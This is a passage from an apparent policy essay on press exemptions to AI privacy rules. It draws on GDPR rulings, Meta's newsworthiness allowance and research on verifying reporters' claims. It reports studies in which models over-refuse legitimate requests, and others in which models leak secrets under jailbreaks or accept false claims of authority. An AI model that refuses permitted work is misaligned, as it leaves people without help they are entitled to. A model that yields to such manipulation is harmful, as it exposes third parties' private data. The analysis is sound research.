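The Civil Liberties Union for Europe adds that a journalist must show a lawful basis for using the data, while the complainant only has to assert a violation. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because in some countries, including England, a newspaper sued for libel must also prove that its story is true. The maximum fine can also be misleading. Forbes paid a tiny fraction of it, and the years of litigation probably cost far more. But an editor deciding whether to print a story doesn't know what the fine will be.

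It is hard to tell how common such claims are. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe cites a 2025 report by CASE, a European coalition against SLAPPs, which recorded 15 cases that used the GDPR as a legal basis and 44 that alleged a breach of privacy. The 15 cases establish that the tactic exists in Europe, but the Union gives neither the total number of cases nor the method of counting them, so the figures cannot show what share of abusive lawsuits relies on data protection. Any such count also depends on who decides which lawsuits are abusive, and campaigners may call a lawsuit abusive more readily than a judge would. But a list of lawsuits leaves out letters that frightened editors into dropping stories, and it may leave out complaints to regulators, such as the one that led to Forbes's fine.

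### Exemptions that go too far

A clear exemption can spare a newsroom this trouble, as a case in Poland shows. Polish law exempts anyone preparing or publishing press material from specified GDPR articles. When the news site Onet reported that the head of the public broadcaster had travelled to Paris after a positive coronavirus test, he complained to the data protection authority that Onet had unlawfully disclosed information about his health. The authority refused to intervene because Onet had obtained the information solely for journalism.

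Austria's Constitutional Court struck down a blanket media exemption from data protection law. According to the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, the judges accepted that journalism needs exceptions wherever data protection rules are incompatible with it. But freedom of expression does not automatically override privacy, so the law has to allow someone to weigh the two. The blanket exemption would have treated a newspaper's publication of a person's medical records the same way as its publication of a minister's expenses.

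Germany also exempts journalists from most of the GDPR, leaving them mainly with duties to keep the data secure and not to use it for anything but journalism. The people they write about can instead sue after publication under the general right of personality, which the court weighs against free expression. On 29 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that this exemption, known as the media privilege, is not a "general privilege of expression". Tabloids and websites can rely on it as well as serious newspapers, but only for journalistic purposes. It would probably not cover someone who posts a neighbour's debts online to embarrass him.

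The German arrangement works because a second body of law applies once a story is published. An AI policy has no equivalent. If a developer exempted all journalism from its privacy rule, no other rule in the policy would necessarily protect the person described, so the exemption itself has to require weighing the public interest against that person's privacy.

A recent Hungarian case shows how a blanket exemption would harm people targeted by the press. In December 2024, activists from the satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party spray-painted directions on the road leading to the hunting lodge of János Lázár, then a government minister. Promenád24, a news site formerly close to Lázár, responded with a smear article that gave one activist's name, home address, car registration number and monthly pay. NAIH fined the publisher 10 million forints, about €27,000. mfor.hu's *Súlyos bírságot kell fizetnie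 a korábban Lázár Jánoshoz közel álló portálnak* (2026) reports that a court has since upheld the fine.

The Hungarian law that had helped the owners of Hell Energy protected a critic of the government in this case, and the publisher was fined five times as much as Forbes. The activist's name may have belonged in a story about the protest, but his address and number plate only helped readers find him. A model asked to draft that article could have described the protest without those details, and it could have declined to help the activists with their directions for the same reason.

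## Meta's newsworthiness allowance

In 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked, burned girl running from a napalm attack. The company, now called Meta, restored it after worldwide criticism, and that October it introduced a "newsworthiness allowance" for posts that break its rules but serve the public interest. No law or court required the allowance, so it is a close precedent for an exemption that an AI developer might write into its own policy.

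### How Meta weighs a post

According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, the company weighs the public interest in a post against the risk of harm. It asks whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or voices a view in a current political debate. It also considers whether the post concerns government or politics, and whether the country is at war, is holding an election, or has a free press. If Meta allows a disturbing post, it adds a warning screen and may hide the post from users under 18.

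Meta does not presume that anyone's posts are newsworthy. Facebook used to presume this of politicians' posts, which amounted to a status test, but stopped in June 2021 while responding to criticism of how it had suspended Donald Trump's account. Webb (2021), writing for the watchdog Media Matters, expected little to change because Facebook would still not fact-check politicians' posts.

An allowance can be "narrow", covering a single post, or "scaled", covering something like a phrase wherever it appears. In one of Meta's examples, a video showed captured Armenian soldiers being beaten and mocked. Meta normally forbids revealing the identity of prisoners of war, but it left the video up behind a warning screen because it had no evidence that such videos led to further mistreatment, similar footage was available elsewhere, and the video could help hold the perpetrators to account.

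This example is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that it removes even newsworthy content when leaving it up "presents a risk of harm". The prisoners faced some risk, so Meta presumably means a risk that outweighs the public interest. An AI developer would need to state this explicitly. Nearly any allegation against an official could harm that person, so a model that took Meta's statement literally would refuse to discuss almost all of them.

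Only Meta's content policy team can grant an allowance. Ordinary reviewers can pass a post up to specialists, but the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its decisions, found that reviewers had no criteria for recognising newsworthy posts. Unlike its rulings on individual posts, the Board's recommendations don't bind Meta, and the company refused when the Board asked it to publish such criteria. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on Sharing Residential Information* that it already teaches reviewers in training that they can escalate posts, and that letting every reviewer make discretionary judgements could introduce bias or inconsistency. In contrast, Google lets trained reviewers weigh the public interest in ordinary delisting requests.

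A chatbot usually has no specialist to consult, so it would have to do the weighing that Meta doesn't trust its own reviewers to do. Meta's worry about inconsistency applies less to one model than to thousands of reviewers with different opinions. But a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, so people can keep rewording it until they get the answer they want.

### What the published counts show

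Meta began publishing the number of allowances in 2022, after pressure from the Board, as Meta (2023) acknowledged in a quarterly update. The latest figures run to June 2025.

| Year to 1 June | Allowances | For politicians | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 (19%) | Not given |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 (13%) | 17 |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 (44%) | 6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 (45%) | 6 |

These numbers are tiny compared with the volume of content Meta handles. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, though few of those could have been newsworthy. Meta's mistaken removals are a better comparison. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and Meta estimates that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of them. Even for 100 billion items, that ceiling would allow nearly 100 million wrong removals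 in three months, although the real number may be far lower.

The counts show that the allowance plays almost no part in everyday moderation. They don't show how many posts it protected, because a single scaled allowance may cover thousands, or how often Meta considered an allowance and refused it. The policy team told the Board that it handles thousands of escalated posts a year and considers each for newsworthiness, which suggests that Meta grants very few allowances. That could be right if most of those posts were worthless or dangerous. Plenty of news also needs no allowance because it breaks no rule.

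Politicians' rising share of allowances is also difficult to interpret. Their allowances rose from 9 in the 2023 figures to 20 in the 2025 figures, while everyone else's fell from 60 to 24. Meta may be favouring politicians despite dropping the old presumption, but the test also gives weight to political speech, which politicians produce more of, and their posts may be more likely to reach the specialists. An AI developer that published figures on its own exemption should include the refusals.

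### Reporting on dangerous organisations

Several of Meta's rules have exceptions of their own. One of the most disputed belongs to its policy on dangerous organisations, which relies on a secret list of thousands of people and groups. The Intercept (2023) reported that the list ranges from terrorists and drug cartels to rebel armies and musical acts. For years Meta banned all praise, support or representation of anyone on it. Users could still report on, condemn or neutrally discuss those listed, but Meta removed posts by default if the user's intention was unclear. It preferred reviewers not to infer intent, because it thought this would make their decisions less subjective and the policy easier to apply at scale.

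In January 2022 India's largest-circulation Urdu newspaper posted on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for girls and women. According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), someone started to report the post to Facebook but did not finish, and the incomplete report triggered an automated check. An Urdu-speaking reviewer decided that the post praised the Taliban and removed it the same day. Meta stopped the page's administrator from publishing for three days and from livestreaming or advertising for longer.

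The newspaper appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer made the same mistake. The post then went into a queue for correcting wrongful removals, but Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers for this work and nobody reviewed it. Meta restored the post five weeks after removing it, once the Board had taken up the case.

Meta could not explain the two reviewers' decisions, because it did not require reviewers to record their reasons. The Board found the decisions understandable, because Meta's internal guidance treated anything that "makes people think more positively about" a listed group as praise, and news that the Taliban would let girls go to school might well do that. The guidance did not define reporting. The Board also worried about the effect on journalists, who often write impartially and leave out the open condemnation a reviewer may be looking for.

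The exemption failed in this case because the people applying it did not know what it covered. Nobody had lied, and the page plainly belonged to a newspaper. The Board thought the post would probably have stayed up if the page had been on a list of accounts, including some news outlets, whose posts Meta's own staff check before removal. The newspaper's status would then have given it a second review without deciding the result. An AI developer could use verified access similarly, by having staff review the refusals that verified reporters dispute.

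Meta later added capacity to the correction queue and revised its penalties. In August 2023 it replaced the blanket ban on praise with a rule that allowed more "social and political discourse", and admitted internally that the old policy had removed more speech than it intended, according to The Intercept. Meta's *DOI Policy Update 2024* (2024) lists peace agreements, elections, human rights, news reporting and academic discussion among the subjects that benefit from the change.

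### Speeches from the Syrian war

The broader exception still required clear intent, which led Meta to remove posts about the conflict in Syria. On 28 November 2024 a user who later told the Board they were a journalist posted a speech by a commander of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the rebel group leading an offensive against the Assad government. The caption contained the commander's name and two hashtags. Meta removed the video within 15 minutes, after nearly 5,000 views. On 7 December, the day before the rebels entered Damascus, another user posted part of a speech by the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with no caption, and Meta removed that too.

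In the Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), Meta argued that the video was not news reporting, even if a journalist had posted it, because the rebels appeared to have made it and the user had shared it in full without editorial intervention. The EU's judges reasoned similarly about Lexbase's unedited court judgments. Meta had previously told the Board that the exception was not a loophole for banned groups to spread their propaganda through others.

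The Board agreed that both posts broke the policy and Meta's rule against calls for violence. But it said that even a brief comment showing the users' purpose might have qualified the posts for the exception in the dangerous organisations policy. A propagandist who has read the policy can therefore exploit the exception by adding a neutral sentence to a speech, while someone following the fighting from a government-controlled city may lack the time to write one or be afraid to. An AI policy that required a sentence about public interest would have the same weakness.

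A majority of the Board nevertheless ordered Meta to restore the posts under a newsworthiness allowance. The Assad government controlled the traditional media, civilians needed to know where the war was heading, and the majority thought sharing the speeches was unlikely to cause more violence. A minority replied that the posts relayed orders to kill and contained little that would help civilians stay safe. The majority's case is stronger for the video, which at least told people that a new offensive had begun. Meta said it had issued no newsworthiness allowances in the months before the government fell. If the majority was right, the low counts are partly due to Meta removing posts it should have allowed.

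Meta also kept some of its rules secret. Its public policy listed three kinds of permitted discussion, while its internal guidance listed a dozen. In February 2025, after al-Sharaa had become interim president, Meta began to allow posts that relayed his official statements, and in May it allowed positive references to him. Users learned of this guidance only when the Board announced the cases. Secrecy makes rules harder to exploit, but it also prevents honest users from knowing how to comply.

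Meta restored both posts. In its response, *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), Meta agreed to consider new wartime measures but did not plan formal research into how the policy affects news reporting in conflicts. In March 2026 it announced a narrower change, under which it would remove content about the QAnon and Antifa movements when a post also contained signs of a threat. The 2026 text of Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* keeps the exception for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

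### Home addresses that are already public

Until Meta changed its rules after a 2022 opinion from the Board, users could post someone's home address if it was already "publicly available". OpenAI's 2025 privacy rule took the opposite position. Meta's internal guidance counted an address as public if at least five news outlets had published it or it appeared in sources such as court records, professional licences or government press releases. Property deeds did not count, even if anyone could read them.

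Meta asked the Oversight Board whether this exception was too generous. The Board's *Policy Advisory Opinion 2021-01 on the Sharing of Private Residential Information* recommended abolishing it for residential information. Like the Strasbourg judges in the Finnish tax case, the Board objected to making a public record far more accessible. Reviewers who applied the exception did not consider whether a particular post was dangerous. A malicious user could also easily cheat the five-outlet rule by inventing news articles. An AI model with web search could be misled in the same way, since it might treat five fake news sites as proof that an address is public.

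The Board accepted that an address can matter to a story about corruption or tax evasion, and expected the newsworthiness allowance to cover such cases. It approved of judging the content rather than whether the person posting was a journalist. But Meta had applied the allowance to its privacy rule only about five times in the previous 12 months. The Board therefore wanted a separate exception for photographs of a house that is itself the subject of a news story, such as the home of a candidate who lives outside the area he wants to represent.

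Telangana Today's *Meta to stop people from sharing private residential info of other users* (2022) reported in April that Meta would end the exception for publicly available addresses. Meta also accepted the exception for photographs and another for the official residences of senior officials. It rejected a proposal to let users share an address with the resident's consent, because it often could not tell whether the resident had agreed. It declined to publish figures on how it enforces the privacy rule, which makes it hard to judge whether the change protected many people or removed much journalism.

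The version of Meta's *Privacy Violations* in force in November 2026 bars users from posting full private addresses, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or contacting a business. A reporter who discovers that her mayor lives in the next town can post a photograph of his house with the story, unless she is organising a protest there, but she can't post his full address. The policy also forbids users to ask for someone's private address, whatever their reason.

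Meta is stricter about stolen material than the U.S. Supreme Court was in the case of the intercepted phone call. It removes private information from a hacked source even if the information concerns a public figure. A newspaper that wanted to post hacked emails on Facebook would need a newsworthiness allowance.

### The torn passport

In August 2025 a German news agency posted a photograph of a passport that a Russian activist had torn up at a press event to protest against torture in Russia. The page with his personal details was visible. Meta's reviewers found that the post broke the privacy rule, but its specialists allowed it as newsworthy. Meta asked the Board whether the rule should be more flexible about protests.

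In the Oversight Board's *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting* (2026), a majority supported the allowance. The activist had invited the press to watch, and the majority thought Meta should respect his choice to accept the risk. The minority pointed out that he had first tried to burn the passport, which would have destroyed the details, and that the agency could have reported the protest without showing them. The minority has the better argument about the photograph, because the story would have been just as complete with the passport number covered.

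The Board also asked Meta to explain how much weight it gives each factor in its newsworthiness test, and to let adults post their own identity details as political speech once it has the technology to recognise such posts. Meta had warned that a looser rule would let people use claims of protest or raising awareness "as a pretext" for exposing someone else. Its automated systems cannot distinguish a user's own passport from another person's. In November 2026 the privacy rule still prohibited posting either.

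## Whether a model can tell a reporter from a pretender

An AI model has trouble verifying a user's job, much as Meta's systems have trouble with passports. When a user says she reports for a local newspaper, usually nothing in the conversation confirms it or rules it out. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some models were more likely to refuse when users explained their role, while others accepted false claims too easily. Developers have started to check security and biology researchers outside the conversation. A press exemption could use similar checks, but they would be hardest on freelancers, exiles and reporters with secret sources.

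### What the model has to go on

A model sees what the user types and attaches, and may also receive the user's account history and messages from the business that built the product. A photograph of a press card is only slightly better evidence than a typed claim, because the model can't tell whether the card is genuine or belongs to the person typing. A message from the business can be the best evidence. For example, a newspaper that makes its staff log in knows who they are, and it risks losing its own access to the model if it lies.

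The company behind a model often has more information about a user than the model does. OpenAI recommends that businesses send it a stable code for each user, made by scrambling an email address or account name. The code lets OpenAI connect one person's requests and block that person without cutting off the whole business, but it doesn't reveal the person's profession. If an account has recently sent many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may also temporarily run extra checks on all its requests, even unrelated ones.

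A similar check for personal data might catch someone who looks up a whole street one house at a time. It would also flag a reporter checking the land holdings of 40 councillors. Such a flag is therefore a better reason for a person to review the account than for the model to refuse.

### Identity, purpose and possible use

Even if a user who says "I'm a reporter" is telling the truth, that doesn't establish what she wants or what someone could do with the answer. A staff reporter with a genuine press card may want the mayor's address because of a private quarrel, while a retired accountant without a card might only want to publish his land deals. A list of the farmland he owns is of little use to a stalker, whoever asks for it.

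A model can judge how its answer might be used from the request itself and, less reliably, judge the user's purpose from how well the request fits their story. It needs evidence from outside the conversation to establish who the user is.

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five chatbots that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the bare claim. ChatGPT added that good answers to technical questions would show knowledge, not identity. Likewise, talking fluently about deadlines and off-the-record briefings doesn't prove that a user is a reporter. Three of the models later accepted the developer claim without outside evidence, although this gained the user no extra access in the tests.

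### When an explanation makes things worse

Honest users who explain their role may be refused more often than those who don't. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which students defend live computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the student's authorisation and 11.6% of the rest, or 12.2% overall.

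When the researchers removed students' statements of authorisation from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have caused most of the extra refusals. Some of the gap may have arisen because students mentioned their authorisation mainly when a request looked dangerous. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks.

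Later studies on other subjects suggest the same. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small open models refused more harmless requests when the user added an unverifiable claim of legal authority. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, a difference that is hard to defend as a policy. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers identified themselves as such and asked models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models still refused 44% of the time on average, mostly on the grounds that the descriptions were too graphic. A reporter with similar interviews might get the same response. The paper doesn't report how often the models refused when the researchers didn't identify themselves, so doing so may have helped a little or not at all.

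A written exemption would achieve little if training had taught the model to distrust users' claims to qualify for it. The developer would have to retrain the model as well as change the policy.

Models also have trouble handling a request's purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in three versions with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. Privacy was one of the two areas where models most often failed to stay safe across all three versions. When the purpose of a privacy request was ambiguous, they also gave comparatively little help that was both safe and useful.

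The researchers then reworded the ambiguous requests without changing their meaning. In about 25% of these sets, a model answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. If such a model applied a purpose test, the result would depend partly on how the requester happened to word the request. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the requests were artificial and another model graded the answers, but the inconsistency is too large to dismiss.

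Uppaal and colleagues also compared ways of answering ambiguous requests. Graders judged 19% of answers unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that, against 52% when it answered directly. Answers that stayed on the original topic but kept to generalities did no better, at 58%. In the mayor's case, this suggests it is safer to check whether he lives inside the town boundary than to discuss in general how people find addresses.

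Refusals also depend on how obviously a request threatens someone's privacy. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), AI agents that could identify people in anonymous data seldom refused unless the request's aim was obviously to identify someone, and some seldom refused even then.

### Passwords and verified records

A developer could avoid judging claims by asking for proof. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest version of this in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*. They gave models a secret and a password, and told them to reveal the secret only to a user who supplied the password. Each of the 500 scenarios had one valid request and one invalid one.

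The frontier models of that time, from OpenAI and Google, correctly handled at least 99.8% of the invalid requests, but released the secret in only 82% to 95% of the valid ones. The scoring may slightly exaggerate the failures on valid requests, because it counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact text of the secret. Under jailbreak attempts, some models leaked more secrets, while others refused more of the users who had the right password.

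Ordinary software compares passwords perfectly, so there is no reason to give a language model this job. Software can check the credential and pass the result to the model, but the model can still make the wrong decision when that result is correct. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained small models to follow the permissions of 20 job roles in an invented company, with the role supplied alongside each request. On one dataset, the most accurate model granted 19% of the requests it should have denied and denied 5% of those it should have granted. Larger models would probably do better.

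The most capable of the newer models are harder to fool. In *The Follow-Up Effect* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues had models decide refunds, insurance claims and similar requests by applying written criteria to a sheet of verified facts. In 130 cases the sheet lacked one required item, such as a receipt, and the customer falsely claimed to have it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of these requests under any condition. Four smaller models approved 0% to 47%, depending on the model and its settings, when the customer simply asserted the missing fact, and some did worse under other conditions.

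GPT-6.1-Sol's score is slightly inflated because its own judgements helped select the cases. It is also unclear how often its strictness leads it to refuse honest customers, because it did not take part in the check where the smaller models approved 205 of 210 eligible requests.

Yao and colleagues also tried telling the models that everything a customer writes is unverified. This sharply reduced wrong approvals in three of the four model families, and the models still approved 207 of the 210 eligible requests. But the warning also made Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, less likely to accept true records. When the verified sheet confirmed the missing item, Haiku without reasoning approved 77% of requests, down from 86%.

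These models had a trustworthy record to check the customer's words against, but a chatbot usually has none when a reporter writes to it. If it treats her claim as unproved, she gets the same answer as anyone else. That is fine if she wants land records that anyone may see, but an exemption that depends on her being a reporter would not help her.

### Why a good check can still admit mostly liars

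Even an accurate check can admit mostly pretenders if few of the people who face it are reporters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives 1,000,000 requests for private data from people who say they are reporters, and that 1% of them are telling the truth. A check that passes 90% of reporters and 5% of pretenders would admit 9,000 of the 10,000 reporters and 49,500 of the 990,000 pretenders. Only about 15% of the people it admitted would be reporters.

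Before the check, the odds that a user is genuine are 1 to 99. A reporter is 18 times as likely as a pretender to pass (90% divided by 5%), so the odds among admitted users are 18 to 99. For half of the admitted users to be genuine, a reporter would have to be 99 times as likely to pass.

| Invented case | Reporters admitted | Pretenders admitted | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
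| Passes every reporter | 10,000 | 49,500 | 17% |
| Passes 1% of pretenders | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Passes 0.1% of pretenders | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| Pretenders learn the wording and half of them pass | 9,000 | 495,000 | 1.8% |
| Pretenders pass as often as reporters | 9,000 | 891,000 | 1% |

Stopping more pretenders changes the mix of people admitted far more than being lenient with reporters does. A check based only on what users write will also get worse over time, because once pretenders learn which words work, they pass as often as reporters do. Repeated attempts also weaken the check. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, about 40% of pretenders who try ten times will get through.

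The result also depends on what people are asking for. If half of those requesting a mayor's land records had a genuine reason, 95% of the people the original check admitted would be genuine. The mistakes would also matter less, because 25,000 unnecessary copies of a public record do far less harm than 49,500 home addresses. Exemptions are therefore best suited to information that few people seek with bad motives and that does little damage if misused.

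### How security and biology researchers get verified access

A developer can stop far more pretenders by vetting users outside the conversation. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for people whose security work the company's models would otherwise block. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. They need a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and every applicant describes the work.

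The two higher tiers are for organisations whose staff attack systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Anthropic wants evidence from testing firms that it can check independently, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or a redacted contract or report. The top tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

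Approval loosens the safeguards without removing them. Anthropic forbids extortion and election interference in every tier, along with any request made with stated malicious intent. It keeps most participants' data to look for misuse and can withdraw access. It aims to decide applications for the lowest tier within two days and for the middle tier within two weeks, though high demand was slowing middle-tier decisions.

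OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, which reduce refusals on particular models. Individual members must verify their identity and register a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account harder to steal. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government document. The programme isn't open in every region, and support staff can't overrule or explain a failed check. OpenAI also removed some individual members' access because of a fault in the verification process, and they had to apply again.

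OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research only to organisations. According to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. A false statement is a breach of contract. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that its specialised life sciences model has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* adds that laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate plan, and that buying a subscription is not enough to get access.

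Applicants to these programmes have to say what they do as well as who they are, which Sweden never required when it issued publishing certificates. They also have a reason not to misuse their access, since a security firm that does so may lose it.

### Whether a press version would work

A large newspaper would pass such a check easily because it has a registered company, staff email addresses and an editor who can sign a contract. People who work alone would find it harder.

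An identity document proves a freelancer's name but not her occupation. She could offer published articles, much as a small testing firm offers client references, or an editor could vouch for her. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan in which the company verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add its other researchers. The plan doesn't loosen any safety rules, but a newspaper could add freelancers in the same way and lose its own access if they abused theirs. This would not help a freelancer researching a story that no editor has bought yet. The accountant could at least prove that she controls her website, and the developer could read what she has published there.

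Exiled reporters are harder to verify. Their passports may have expired, the government they fled may have closed their newspaper, and many write under false names to protect relatives at home. They may also live in a region that the programme does not serve. A press freedom organisation that knows them could vouch for them without giving the developer their legal names, if the developer accepted its word.

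A register of verified reporters is itself dangerous. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* says an identity check can leave the company with a scan of the user's identity document, a photograph or video, and facial measurements. A government that obtained those records could identify reporters who write under false names. Penetration testers seldom face this risk. It would also be unacceptable for a government to be involved in approving reporters, as it is in approving members of Anthropic's top security tier.

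Applicants to security programmes describe their current work, but a press programme should consider only past work, to protect sources, and should delete the evidence applicants submit once it has made a decision.

New technology may eventually reduce how much a reporter has to reveal. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials in which a trusted model reads someone's authenticated private data, such as emails or bank records, and certifies a single claim about it. A freelancer might use one to prove that newspapers had paid her for articles over the past year, without showing which newspapers or who she is. The prototype works on real financial and email accounts. But the paper also examines how applicants could manipulate the data to get a misleading credential, and how a badly chosen model could leak what it read, so for now a human referee is the safer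 choice for an exile.

### The case for and against press cards

A developer could avoid much of this work by accepting press cards. The issuer knows the trade and has already checked the holder, so the developer would not have to decide who counts as a journalist. If the issuer keeps an online register, software can confirm a card quickly. A pretender would have to deceive the issuer instead of typing a plausible sentence, which is the kind of change that matters most in the base-rate example. The issuer can also withdraw a card from someone who abuses it.

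The main objection is that whoever issues press cards can revoke them for bad reasons. In March 2026, US judge Paul Friedman ruled the Pentagon's press policy unconstitutional and ordered it to restore the credentials of reporters, including some from The New York Times. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Media News Daily* (2026) reports that in April he found the Pentagon had not complied. In June, according to Poynter's *Loss of Access*, the Pentagon closed its press office to reporters without an appointment.

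Those credentials control entry to a military building, which has to limit visitors. But if an AI developer had relied on the Pentagon's list, reporters would have lost the model's help with stories about the Pentagon just when they lost access to its staff. Unions and publishers' associations issue many other press cards. A developer that accepts press cards should therefore accept them from several independent issuers, none of them a government.

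Cards also exclude people like the accountant, and a genuine card doesn't make it safe to give a reporter her former husband's new address. A developer could accept a card as one form of evidence, alongside published work or an editor's word, and still refuse some requests no matter who makes them. It would also have to avoid requiring verification for ordinary help. If the model reserved public land records for verified users, the accountant would be worse off than she was without any exemption.

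## What the cases share, and a draft exemption tested on eight requests

Most people who ask a chatbot about a mayor's land will never go through a verification scheme, so an exemption has to work for unverified users. The eight cases differ in who applies the test and what they can examine.

| Case | Who decides | When | Test | Evidence | Remedy for the person named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2025 privacy rule | The model | Before disclosure | Whether the information is private, with no exemption | The request | None in the rule |
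| Finnish tax records | Regulator, then courts | After publication | Journalistic purpose and contribution to public debate | Form and scale of the publication | Complaint to the ombudsman, who can seek a ban |
| Swedish certificates and Lexbase | A licensing agency; since the 2026 ruling, courts and the regulator | Before publication; now after it | Status; now purpose and working methods | Registration; now editing, fact-checking and ethics | Defamation claim; now also complaints and compensation |
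| British journalism exemption | Publisher, then regulator or judge | Before publication, with review afterwards | Reasonable belief in the public interest | Policies, notes and earlier articles | Complaint or lawsuit |
| American newsworthiness | Editor, then judge or jury | Before publication, with review afterwards | Legitimate public concern | The story and how each fact relates to it | Damages, if the person proves the case |
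| Google and the right to be forgotten | Google, then regulator or court | After the page appears in results | Balancing, usually in favour of privacy | The link and the person's explanation | Delisting, with further appeal |
| Hungarian rich lists | Regulator and courts | Before publication (injunctions) or after it (fines) | Balancing, with no specific exemption | The publisher's own weighing of interests | Injunction, complaint or lawsuit |
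| Meta's newsworthiness allowance | A specialist team | After posting | Public interest against risk of harm | The post and its political context | Reporting the post to Meta |

In nearly every case, someone can examine the decision once the information has been released. Outside bodies that ruled in advance did badly. A Swedish agency certified databases of criminal records without asking what they were for, and Hungarian courts stopped Forbes from naming a family in a list that the country's supreme court later found lawful.

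### A known publisher and an unknown user

When Naomi Campbell sued the Mirror, the judges knew who had published the story, could read it and could order the newspaper to pay. An editor who invents a public-interest reason for a story has to defend it under questioning, and the judge can disbelieve her.

A model has to answer at once, usually without knowing who is asking. It has no story to read yet, and the person named in the request isn't there to contradict the user. If the user turns out to have lied, the developer can do little more than close the account.

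Courts can also manage with vaguer wording. Phrases such as "reasonable belief" gain meaning over the years as appeal judges correct lower courts and later judges follow published decisions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI training has no comparable safeguards, which makes an ambiguous rule riskier there than in a statute. If a developer wrote only "unless disclosure is in the public interest", each model would have to decide what that meant without case law to guide it.

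A model does have some information that doesn't depend on the user's honesty. The request shows what kind of fact the user wants, how many people it covers and whether the user supplied the material. A model with web search can often check whether the person named holds public office.

### Rules for drafting

The exemption should therefore depend on what the user asks for and whom the request is about, not on the job the user claims to have. If few of the people who claim to be reporters really are, most of those who pass even an accurate check will be impostors.

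In Lexbase, the Court of Justice of the European Union asks first whether an activity is journalism and then how sensitive the data is. A model should reverse this order, because it can recognise a home address at once but can rarely tell whether a user is doing journalism. The court's reasoning also describes journalists as editing material "on a regular or professional basis", but its final answer omits that phrase. A developer should omit it too, since it might exclude a retired accountant who publishes a single investigation.

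Lists of people need their own prohibition, like the limits Finland placed on the tax data and the Swedish Supreme Court placed on a news agency's database. The GDPR allows a comprehensive register of criminal convictions only under official control. A model can still help with research on a whole town if it gives totals without names.

Home addresses, health information and facts about children should also have fixed rules, because wrong case-by-case judgements about them do the most damage. Google and Meta already come close to having fixed rules for home addresses.

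The clause should also be more lenient about documents the user already has than about new facts, as OpenAI's transformation exception is. But it should stop a model from turning a large leak into a directory of home addresses.

Whatever the exemption allows, the developer should still keep logs and people should still be able to complain, as they can under Article 85. The EU court added that national procedures must not make such rights "impossible in practice or excessively difficult" to use. A complaints form alone would not meet that standard, so the developer would also have to review a sample of answers. Its records should show the kind of fact involved and the paragraph the model applied, but should not include copies of uploaded documents, because an authority could use those to look for a reporter's source.

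Published advice also covers wording. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), who had led safety and civic integrity teams at OpenAI and Facebook, recommend defining key terms once, splitting up broad categories and listing exclusions before inclusions. They also found that a model tends to apply the first category that fits and ignore later ones, so the order of categories matters. Google advises developers to write detailed policies that include exceptions with examples.

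An exception should not have exceptions of its own. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), who sell a rival product, tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of 68 scenarios about an invented spacecraft law, but got each of the other seven wrong ten times in a row. A more detailed prompt reduced the wrongful denials from seven to four, but led the model to approve 20 cases that it should have refused. By April, the model offered under the same name got nearly all the cases right, so the weakness may already have gone. But a rule with fewer layers is also easier for people to check.

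### An illustrative clause

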